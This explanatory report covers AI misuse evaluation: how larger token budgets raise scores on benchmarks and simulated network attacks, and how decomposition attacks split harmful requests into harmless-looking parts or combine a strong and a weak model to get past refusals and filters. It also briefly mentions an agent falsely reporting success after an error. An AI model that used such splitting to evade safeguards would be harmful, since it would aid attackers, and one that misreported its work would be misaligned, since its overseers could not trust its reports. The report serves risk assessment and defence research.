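The gains on the two software tests were small because the usual budget was already large, and models had made most of their progress by the time they reached it. The small gain on HealthBench has a different cause, since its usual budget is tiny and all six models still stopped improving within it. The researchers cannot say whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grading was at fault or their method did not suit the test.

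McFadyen and colleagues checked whether a curve had flattened by measuring the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converting it into percentage points per tenfold increase. A model that rises from 60% to 61.5% in the last doubling is still gaining about 5 points per tenfold increase (1.5 / log₁₀ 2). They counted anything below 1 point as nearly flat. On AISI's 71 security puzzles, all ten models tested were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

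### Why two figures for the same software tests differ

AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of about one point or less on the same two tests. The results differ mainly because AISI measures from 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues measure from 7.3 million and 16 million, after most of the improvement has already happened.

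The units probably differ too. AISI also gives a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions above 1 million tokens. In the paper, scores on those two tests rose by no more than 12 points from the same or a lower starting point, so the 22% looks like a relative increase. The models' final scores on both software tests were close to 66%. If the 25% is also relative, a final score of 66% would mean a starting score of about 53% and a gain of 13 points.

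Published TerminalBench scores probably miss more than the one-point figure suggests. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the test's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less. McFadyen and colleagues put the lower end of the usual range at about 930,000 tokens, and a model stopped there would lose much of the gain that AISI describes.

### Who picks the right answer?

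On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they were not. Feedback let them keep searching, and they needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the gain, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. In a statistical comparison, feedback reliably increased success on these two tests but not on the other three.

Even the 9 points depend on some help with choosing the right answer, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model or a user could have told which one. In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests when they counted only the first or the last answer. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their right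 answers once they had them. In a small pilot, having a second model choose the best answer recovered much of the loss on some tests.

A person without an answer key should expect to gain less than 9 points from resubmitting difficult academic questions, unless they can recognise a right answer some other way. Pass@k also overstates the gain for people who can't tell which answer is right, because it counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts is correct.

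A larger token budget would not have helped most of the runs without feedback. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of these runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out, which fits with scores still rising at the cap.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A user can spend a fixed budget on one long run or on several shorter runs in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of the budget each, and counted the ten as a success if any of them worked.

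| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |

Short runs did best on the two question-and-answer tests, where starting over loses little progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget helped from a total of about 219,000 tokens. On the other three tests, which require the model to build on its work over many steps, splitting helped only near the top of the range, at 5 million tokens or more. With smaller budgets, a run given a tenth of the tokens ended before the model had made much progress.

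The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and its scores were often well above or well below those of two stronger models. Taking the best of ten scores favours answers that the grader scored too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies to an average, not to a best-of-ten score. The same problem affects HealthBench's resubmission gains but hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

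On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several short runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who measures persistence only by repeating short attempts will therefore miss more and more of what new models can do.

### How budgets change the measured pace of progress

Newer models also scored higher than older ones at the largest budgets on nearly every test. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues compared the models task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it, which excludes most lucky guesses. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six tests in this analysis, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. Most of the progress thus came from solving harder tasks more reliably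 rather than from solving the same tasks with fewer tokens.

Security tasks show how much this matters. In the study by AISI and Irregular, AISI raised its budget to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget:

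success ≈ a + b · log₂(budget).

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Large budgets can therefore reveal a great deal, but each further gain requires many more tokens than the one before.

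AISI summarises its results as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. For the best models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough. As of May 2026, the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, so the estimate appears to exceed anything AISI had tested.

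Another recent model's horizon grew sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, with the same twentyfold increase in token budget. AISI's formula for how many tokens long tasks need implies that the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold if tokens had been the only constraint. The smaller increase suggests that many of the model's remaining failures came from a lack of skill.

For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At a 60% faster rate, they would double about every 2.9 months. The two estimates cover different periods, so this comparison only indicates the size of the effect. But a government that relied on the small-budget trend would expect a given ability to arrive later than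 it does.

### What a long run costs

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100, depending on the challenge. Tests are expensive because evaluators need many runs. Testing one model five times on each of 71 puzzles takes 355 runs, or about $3,550 at AISI's average cost, and an evaluator may have a dozen models to test. An attacker with a single target pays for only a handful of runs, so they may easily afford a budget per run that would strain a testing programme.

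Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. Suppose a program for restoring old photographs succeeds in 1% of runs with a $1 limit, 20% with a $5 limit and 25% with a $20 limit. If each run uses its full limit, the cost per success is $100, $25 and $80 respectively. The $5 limit is the most economical because cheaper runs end too early and more expensive ones mostly prolong failures. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their harder challenges, where the cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased.

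Someone who wants many successes would stop near the lowest point of the curve, but a person who badly wants one particular success might continue well past it.

Open-weight models can make long runs cheaper still. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. But the price of tokens is a poor guide to what a model achieves with them. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as an Anthropic model released seven months earlier.

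### Long attacks on simulated networks

That simulation, called The Last Ones, is a cyber range, an artificial network in which a model has to carry out a series of steps by itself. The network has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average and the newest, Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires no technical skill from the operator, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run reached step 22 of 32.

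Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps. A later version did so in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all of these successful runs would have counted as failures under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses to track progress.

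AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

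Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. With a cap of 50 million tokens, which was generous at the start of 2026, at least half of its runs would have failed, and the model would have scored 50% or less instead of 100%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cites AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI describes its results as a lower bound.

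The successes also have limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and an error in the network's configuration gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automatic protections, but no security team was watching it, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' systems.

A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits to the same generation of models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at ten multi-stage scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten at least once. Against real software and devices, it solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI's result on Zero Energy, which is also a hardened network, does not contradict this conclusion, given the configuration error and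 the missing defenders.

### What carries over to misuse

All of these gains came from the model working alone. The operator supplies a goal and pays for the tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used methods that anyone could copy. A larger budget can therefore help people who would not know how to improve a prompt or correct a model's mistakes. An attacker with those skills may get further. Zorz notes that a person steering the model could have improved the results on Zero Energy, but AISI did not test this.

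AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. An attacker's best alternative to a leading closed model may now be an open-weight model, and AISI found that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026. For that attacker, the uplift from spending $168 on a leading closed model is how much more it achieves than an open-weight model would for the same amount.

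The case for applying these results to misuse is strongest in computer security, where the model can check its own work during the run. AISI expects extra computing to help most with such work and less where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. It also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for every kind of software task.

None of the seven tests concerned biological or chemical weapons. The closest are HealthBench, where a larger budget added almost nothing, and Humanity's Last Exam, where much of the gain depended on an answer key. The models answered both sets of written questions without tools. These results give little reason to expect gains as large as those in security, but they cannot rule out gains for a model that can search the literature or run simulations.

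Even in security, a long run may help an attacker less against a real target than in a test. Testers can reset a cyber range, but on a live network each failed attempt during a 15-hour run may alert someone who can block the attacker's access. The time horizon at 50 million tokens therefore applies most directly to work that attackers can do on their own machines.

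## How can harmless answers from safe models add up to harmful help?

More attempts and a larger budget do not help a user whose request the model always refuses, but splitting the request into harmless-looking parts may. In this kind of decomposition attack, the model gives only answers that its developer finds acceptable, and nobody tricks it into doing otherwise.

### What several answers reveal together

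A quiz show hides a prize behind one of eight numbered doors. The host may answer yes-or-no questions about the prize as long as each answer leaves at least four doors possible. A contestant asks whether the prize is behind one of doors 1 to 4, whether it is behind door 1, 2, 5 or 6, and whether it is behind an odd-numbered door. The host may answer all three questions, because each answer by itself rules out only four doors. But together, the three answers always identify the right door. If they are no, yes and no, for example, the first leaves doors 5 to 8, the second leaves 5 and 6, and the third leaves only 6.

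*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test AI models make the mistake of checking whether any single reply is harmful, when safety depends on what an attacker can work out from all the replies together. The paper distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a forbidden output, so a tester can detect success by inspecting each output. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and doesn't mind if every reply looks harmless. Training a model to resist jailbreaks protects against security adversaries but may do nothing about inferential ones.

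The model can't solve the problem by judging each request more carefully either. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that an attacker can withhold the context the model needs to make the right decision. A host who heard only the question about odd-numbered doors could not know that the contestant had already narrowed the choice to two.

### How to measure the leak

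Glukhov and colleagues compare how strongly the attacker believes in the right answer before and after seeing the model's replies. If that probability is p₀ before and p₁ after, the "impermissible information leakage" is

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. For the eight doors, it grows as follows.

| Answers heard | Doors still possible | Belief in the right door | Leakage in bits |
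|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 3 |

The logarithm depends only on the factor by which the attacker's belief grows, so it is the same for a rise from 10% to 90% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying it by p₁ accounts for how sure the attacker ends up. The leakage is therefore 2.85 bits in the first case but only 0.03 bits in the second, where the attacker ends up only 0.9% sure.

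The three answers together leak 3 bits, but a host who added up their separate leaks would expect only 0.75, because each answer leaks 0.25 bits to a contestant who has heard nothing else. The sum is too low because an answer reveals more to someone who already has some of the information. For a contestant with two doors left, the answer to the question about odd numbers leaks a whole bit.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore set a limit, ε, on the average leakage from one reply to any attacker in a chosen set. These attackers may start with different beliefs. If the replies are independent of one another given what the attacker already believes, k replies can leak at most kε. Otherwise, the bound needs an extra term for the connections between replies. In the quiz, the limit has to be at least 1 bit to cover contestants with two doors left. That allows three answers to leak 3 bits, which is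 the amount they leaked.

The researchers tested the idea on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They started with 744 questions that automatic filters would block if asked directly, then removed those the attacker could already answer with confidence. The attacker, a small open-weight model, could ask a larger model protected by filters up to six questions before answering the original one. In one example, three replies raised the attacker's belief in the right answer from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of about 3.25 bits. On average, splitting questions this way extracted more information than an established automated jailbreak and set off the filters less often.

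Multiple-choice questions make splitting easier than it often is in practice, because the attacker can ask about each listed option in turn. Someone who starts with an open question has no such list. Subject experts also did not consider the test questions openly dangerous, so the experiment shows that information can leak through filters, but not that the information would be enough to cause harm.

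### What a limit on leakage costs

A developer could prevent all leakage by having the model answer nothing. Any weaker limit still takes something away from honest users, and Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound on how much a model that obeys the limit can tell them:

what an honest user learns ≤ ε + A + B.

A is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain even if the answer to the harmful question were known. B is the information in the reply that supports harmless conclusions. The bound must hold for every harmful question and every attacker on the developer's list, so it is set by the combination of question and attacker with the smallest A + B.

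Suppose a stagehand has to put a spotlight behind the prize door. The stagehand needs the same information a cheating contestant wants, so A is zero, and a host who keeps the secret from the contestant has to keep most of it from the stagehand too. A decorator who asks about the colour of the curtains loses nothing, because knowing where the prize is would not answer that question. Honest users therefore lose the most help in subjects where their questions overlap with harmful ones, as a vaccine researcher's might.

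The paper proposes a mechanism called randomised response, which enforces a limit by adding chance to the replies. If the host gives a false answer a quarter of the time, a contestant who trusts all three answers finds the prize only 42% of the time (0.75³) instead of always. But anyone with an honest reason to ask also gets a false answer a quarter of the time. If the host decides afresh each time whether to lie, the errors also tend to average out when someone repeats the same questions. The guarantee therefore applies only to a stated number of questions, which the developer has to be able to count.

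Glukhov and colleagues take this approach from data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people by deleting names from data sets before publishing them, but researchers identified individuals by combining the data with other sources. Differential privacy, the mathematical framework that followed, limits how much any one person's data can affect what is released, usually by adding noise. Today's language models have no comparable guarantee. The usefulness bound applies to any defence that meets the limit, but it doesn't show how to build one that works well for open-ended text.

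### An attacker with several models

In the quiz, one host answers every question. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, consider an attacker who can choose between models that differ in ability and in willingness to help. Their threat model, a precise description of what the attacker can do, works as follows:

1. The attacker has a set of models and a test r, which gives 1 if an output achieves the harmful goal and 0 if it does not.
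2. In each round, the attacker looks at the record of earlier rounds and chooses a model and a prompt.
3. The chosen model returns an output. If r is 1, the attacker has succeeded.
4. If r is 0, the attacker starts another round, and gives up after N rounds.

If the attacker sends the same prompt to one model every time, this is ordinary retrying, and the chance of success is pass@N. The threat model also includes an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each failure. Because r is never wrong, it acts as a perfect verifier.

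The argument depends on what counts as a safe model. The version published in 2025 calls a model safe for a given harmful task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself, which is roughly what developers test before release. A model might meet this definition because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output. That definition would make a spell-checker unsafe, because it will correct a threatening letter, and would make a powerful new model safe even if people could combine it with an older one to do new kinds of harm. They conclude that safety is better treated as a property of all the available models together.

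They also assume that the attacker has limits, because someone who could already produce the harmful output could "misuse" any model by having it copy that output, which wouldn't show that the model had helped. They see two situations in which an attacker would need the models. In the first, the attacker is automating the work, and has to fix a strategy in advance and let it run without doing each job by hand. In the second, the models are better than any human at the task.

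### How two models divide the work

Many harmful tasks have a part that is difficult but harmless and a part that is harmful but easy. A strong model that refuses harmful requests can do the difficult part, and a weak model that does not refuse them can do the harmful part. If the task needs both parts and success on one does not affect the other, the chance of completing it is the strong model's chance of success on its part multiplied by the weak model's chance of success on its part.

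| Who does the work | Hard, harmless part | Easy, harmful part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0.9 | 0 (refuses) | 0 |
| Weak model alone | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Strong model for the hard part, weak model for the harmful part | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Tested alone, these models would score 0% and 4%, and an evaluator could not tell from either score that the pair succeeds 72% of the time. The pair succeeds 18 times as often as the weak model alone. This ratio depends only on how much better the strong model is at the hard part (0.9 / 0.05), because the 0.8 appears in both products and cancels out.

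If the weak model improved until it could do the hard part with probability 0.6, it would succeed 48% of the time by itself. The pair would still succeed 72% of the time, but the strong model would multiply the attacker's chances by only 1.5. Progress in open-weight models can therefore reduce what a strong model adds while making the attacker more dangerous overall. A developer who looks only at the risk its own model adds would see an improvement.

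### The 2024 experiment

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this division of labour on a programming task. The goal was a working program with a particular security weakness, of the kind an attacker might try to slip into shared software. They had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems and suggest three weaknesses for each, which gave 300 cases. A strong model wrote an ordinary program for each problem, and a weak model then altered it.

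They compared this with two baselines. In one, a single model got the whole request at once. In the other, a single model did both parts of the split task, which separates the effect of splitting from the effect of using two models. The table shows the share of cases each weak model solved, alone and with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three strong models.

| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, task split in two | With Claude 3 Opus |
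|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The best-known result is the pairing of Opus with Llama 2 70B, which solved 43% of the cases, while neither model solved more than about 3% alone. Opus alone scored zero, with or without splitting, because it refused. Llama lacked the skill to write the program, and Opus supplied that skill. Refusals by Llama do not explain the difference, because Llama failed to return a program in 46% of its attempts at the whole task but in only 3% of its attempts at the split task, and its success rate hardly changed.

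In the other rows, the size of the gain depends on the pair. Splitting alone made the two Mistral models worse, probably because a faulty program from the first step left them little to build on in the next. Mixtral gained only six percentage points from working with Opus. Llama 2 13B also gained little, in its case because it still refused most of the time, which made it a poor choice for the harmful part.

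GPT-4 graded the results by judging whether each program would work and whether it contained the weakness. The researchers used it because paying security experts to check 12,000 programs would have cost too much, and they admit that some of them struggled to judge the programs without such help. Reading a program is also less reliable than running it. They argue that grading errors should affect single models and pairs alike. Even a good deal of error would not explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but it might explain the six-point gain for Mixtral. The choice of problems may also be biased, since the model that wrote them was the strong partner in the most successful pairs.

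Pairs of models also did better than either model on its own in the paper's three other experiments, which covered explicit images, hacking scripts and tweets meant to manipulate simulated readers. For tweets aimed at one reader, though, most of the improvement came from splitting the task alone. The researchers graded the images themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, so the pattern does not rest only on GPT-4's judgement.

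All of these models are obsolete, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. The experiment still matters because it showed that two models could each pass a safety test and yet produce harmful help when used together. Each pair went through the steps only once, with almost no randomness in the replies, so the experiment did not measure how much retrying would add.

Defenders see only half of this arrangement, because an attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computer and send the strong model's developer nothing but harmless requests. User-level monitoring, which judges a user's requests together over time, can't show what happens on the attacker's computer. The 2025 version suggests that online platforms could screen for harmful results, such as deliberately flawed code, but this would not help against an attacker who never uploads anything. The attacker may not even need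 access to the strong model at the time of the attack. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a protected model's harmless answers and closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted strong one.

### Finding the right pieces

The contestant in the quiz succeeds because each of the three answers adds new information. Someone who asked whether the prize was behind doors 1 to 4, then whether it was behind doors 5 to 8, would learn nothing from the second answer. Splitting a task well requires some knowledge of how the task is structured, which a beginner may not have.

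An attacker can use a model to split up a question, as Glukhov and colleagues did, but their attacker model often did it badly. In one case, the original question gave a computer program and asked what it would print. The attacker model asked six questions about values in the program without including the program, and got no useful answer. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that such failures partly explain why splitting worked less well in computer security than in biology.

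Some questions can't be split into useful parts. If the only way to know a metal's melting point is to look it up, nobody can work it out from a series of easier questions. The user then has to ask for the fact directly, and the model can refuse.

Better models should write better sub-questions, and later results partly support this. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o, by then an old model, to split 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company's computer systems into parts. Three safety filters each judged about 97% of the parts harmless. The researchers then gave the parts one by one to AI agents that kept no memory of the earlier conversation.

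Six of the seven agents refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks, but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. Their success rates rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. The remaining agent refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its success rate doubled from 16% to 32% with splitting. These agents included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so newer refusal training has not stopped task splitting from working.

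One capable model was enough for the 2026 tasks because hardly any part of them looked harmful by itself. In the 2024 experiment, Opus scored zero when it did both parts of the task. One of those parts was openly harmful, so the attacker needed another model that would do it. A weak model is therefore necessary only if a harmful part remains after splitting.

Kothamasu and colleagues built their tasks to be splittable, so their results show how agents behave when a task divides neatly, but not how many harmful tasks do. Anthropic has reported one real hacking campaign in which the attackers broke up their work this way.

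### Errors add up

Each extra part of a task adds another chance to fail. If a task has six parts and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, the chance of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. With twelve parts it is 28%. Splitting therefore helps only if the parts are much easier than the whole task, or if the model refuses the whole task.

If the attacker can check each part and try it twice, the chance of getting each part right rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of getting all six right rises to 94%. Checking only the finished result is much less efficient, because a failure doesn't reveal which part was wrong and the attacker may have to redo all six. Without any check, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In one task used by Kothamasu and colleagues, an agent misread a reply and passed the wrong value on to all the later parts, reporting success throughout.

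In that study, agents' mistakes caused most of the failures on split tasks (68% to 97%, depending on the agent), and refusals caused the rest. The two newest closed models did worse than smaller, older models from the same companies. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 48% of the split tasks, while GPT-5-mini completed 68%. The newer models refused somewhat more often, but the researchers attribute most of the difference to overthinking.

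The simple formula did not fit the results well, though. GPT-5-mini's 68% success rate on tasks with an average of six parts implies a success rate of about 94% on each part. If every part had that same chance of success, the rate for whole tasks would fall from about 82% with three parts to 56% with nine. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent trend, but their comparison is weak because only one task had three parts, only one had nine, and tasks of different lengths differed in other ways.

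In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failed runs, the first mistake came in the last third of the parts. If every part were equally likely to go wrong, slightly more of the first mistakes would come near the beginning, because a run only reaches the later parts if the earlier ones went well. The last parts were apparently harder, perhaps because they depended on everything before them. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore be misleading, and an evaluator would do better to measure each part at its position in the sequence.

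### Would the attacker have managed anyway?

Someone who can split a task, recognise good answers and assemble them may already know most of what they need. If so, the strong model adds little, even if the pair scores well. This objection has some force because the threat model assumes a limited attacker without showing that real attackers are limited in that way. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* applied splitting to harder questions and found smaller gains in computer security than in biology. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't already know the answer.

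However, carrying out a task takes different skills from planning it or checking the result. A person can know that a house extension needs foundations, wiring and a roof, and can tell whether a light works, without being able to do any of the building or wiring. As with the radio repairers, how much the model adds depends on what the person could do alone. The strong model in the earlier example would make almost no difference to an attacker who could already do the hard part with probability 0.85.

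Automation further complicates the objection. An expert who could write one harmful program in a day can do far more damage with a pair of models that writes a hundred overnight, even though the models give the expert no new ability. Comparing success rates on a single task would not capture this increase.

The attacker may also find some of the parts in a textbook. Suppose the quiz show publishes a rule that the prize is always behind an even-numbered door. Every contestant then starts with four possible doors, and the question about odd numbers reveals nothing new. The other two answers raise the contestant's belief from 25% to 100%, so the host has leaked 2 bits instead of 3. The measure works only if p₀ reflects everything the attacker could have learned elsewhere.

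Neither of the original experiments gave the attacker a search engine or a library as a starting point. Glukhov and colleagues compared the attacker model with itself before it had asked any questions, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt compared a pair of models with each model alone. The gains they measured are therefore probably larger than the uplift a real person would get. But a textbook helps only a reader who can find the right passage and see how it applies to the task. If a model can supply that passage in answer to a vague question, it gives some uplift even when every fact in its reply is public.

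## How much does splitting a task help when the task is hard?

An attacker has no reason to split up a task if a model without refusals can already do all of it at once. How much splitting helps therefore depends on how hard the task is, and many safety tests use tasks too easy to show any gain.

Suppose a translation agency has a cheap model that accepts every job and an expensive one that refuses legal documents. On 100 sentences of schoolbook French, the cheap model gets 95 right, so the expensive one can add at most five. On 100 clauses of medieval property law, the cheap model gets 10 right. If the agency has the expensive model translate single phrases that don't look legal, and the cheap model combine the translations, the agency might get 60 right.

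Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the uplift from a strong model as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here T is a set of tasks, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when the attacker simply asks it. For the medieval clauses, Δ is 60 − 10, or 50 percentage points. (The paper is a revision of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, and its lead author is not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*.)

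Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio would give 6 for the same clauses. Unlike a ratio, a difference stays finite when the weak model scores zero. The new formula also uses a weak model where Vaccaro and colleagues use a person. Brown and colleagues argue that a weak model is a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert, which seems fair as long as nobody reads Δ as a measurement of what people can do.

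Existing test sets could not show much uplift. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, most models scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak, including weak ones. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions, so an attacker would have had almost no refusals to get around.

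### Finding questions that are both hard and refused

Brown and colleagues therefore built their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful, which it did without much objection, and then applied three selection rules to 4,800 candidates:

1. The question must have an answer that capable models can find. DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, none of which refused much, all had to choose the same option. This left 4,042 questions.
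2. A safety-trained model must refuse the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as the judges, and 1,227 questions remained.
3. Weak models must get it wrong. Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B had to fail in at least four of five runs.

The researchers kept 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. The paper's appendix gives a slightly different account, in which three rounds of writing produced 7,500 candidates, 57 were left, and the researchers then dropped seven that resembled others. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way.

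The new questions seem to measure knowledge of biology. Brown and colleagues took ten models that seldom refuse and compared their ranking by general ability on biology tests with their ranking on the new questions. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means identical order. For the biology part of WMDP, it was only 0.11.

In the attack, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into parts, sent the parts to a strong model, and used the replies to pick an option. The researchers compared this attack with several established jailbreaks. Every method could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The researchers also tested an improved version of the splitting attack, in which the small model had first practised on harmless exam questions.

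| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

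Splitting helped most with the models that scored lowest when asked directly. It raised GPT-5's score by 44 to 49 points and o3-mini's by about four. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most questions when asked directly, but splitting still added 15 to 17 points.

The improved attack had a large advantage over jailbreaks only on GPT-5. The best jailbreak did as well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and better on Gemini. All seven models are old, and newer ones may respond differently to both methods.

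Splitting did not get past every refusal, either, evidently because many of the parts still looked suspicious. Of the strong models, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, so the small model had to choose its answers with about half of the replies missing.

### Getting past refusal, or just more computing?

Twelve calls use more computing than one, so the gain could come from the extra computing rather than from avoiding refusals. To test this, Brown and colleagues also split ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer freely. If extra computing explained the gain, splitting should have helped there too, but it lowered accuracy compared with asking the strong model directly. This is likely because a strong model reasons better about a whole question than a weak model does about a set of partial answers.

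On the harmful questions, with GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x22B as the weak one, accuracy rose as the number of parts increased. GPT-4.1 is an odd choice here because it had already written the questions and answered them during selection. In this comparison the direct request gets no answer, but that looks more like an assumption of the experiment than something GPT-4.1 did.

The control also changes two things at once, since WMDP questions are easier and the models refuse them less often. Splitting might help with hard questions and hurt with easy ones. The o3-mini result makes this less likely, because o3-mini answered most of the same hard questions when asked and gained only about four points from splitting, not much more than the margin of error.

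When Qwen2.5-7B did everything itself, including answering the parts, it scored between 28% and 33%. Training it to split questions better made almost no difference unless a strong model answered the parts. So for these exam questions, most of the gain comes from knowledge that the strong model would have withheld if asked directly.

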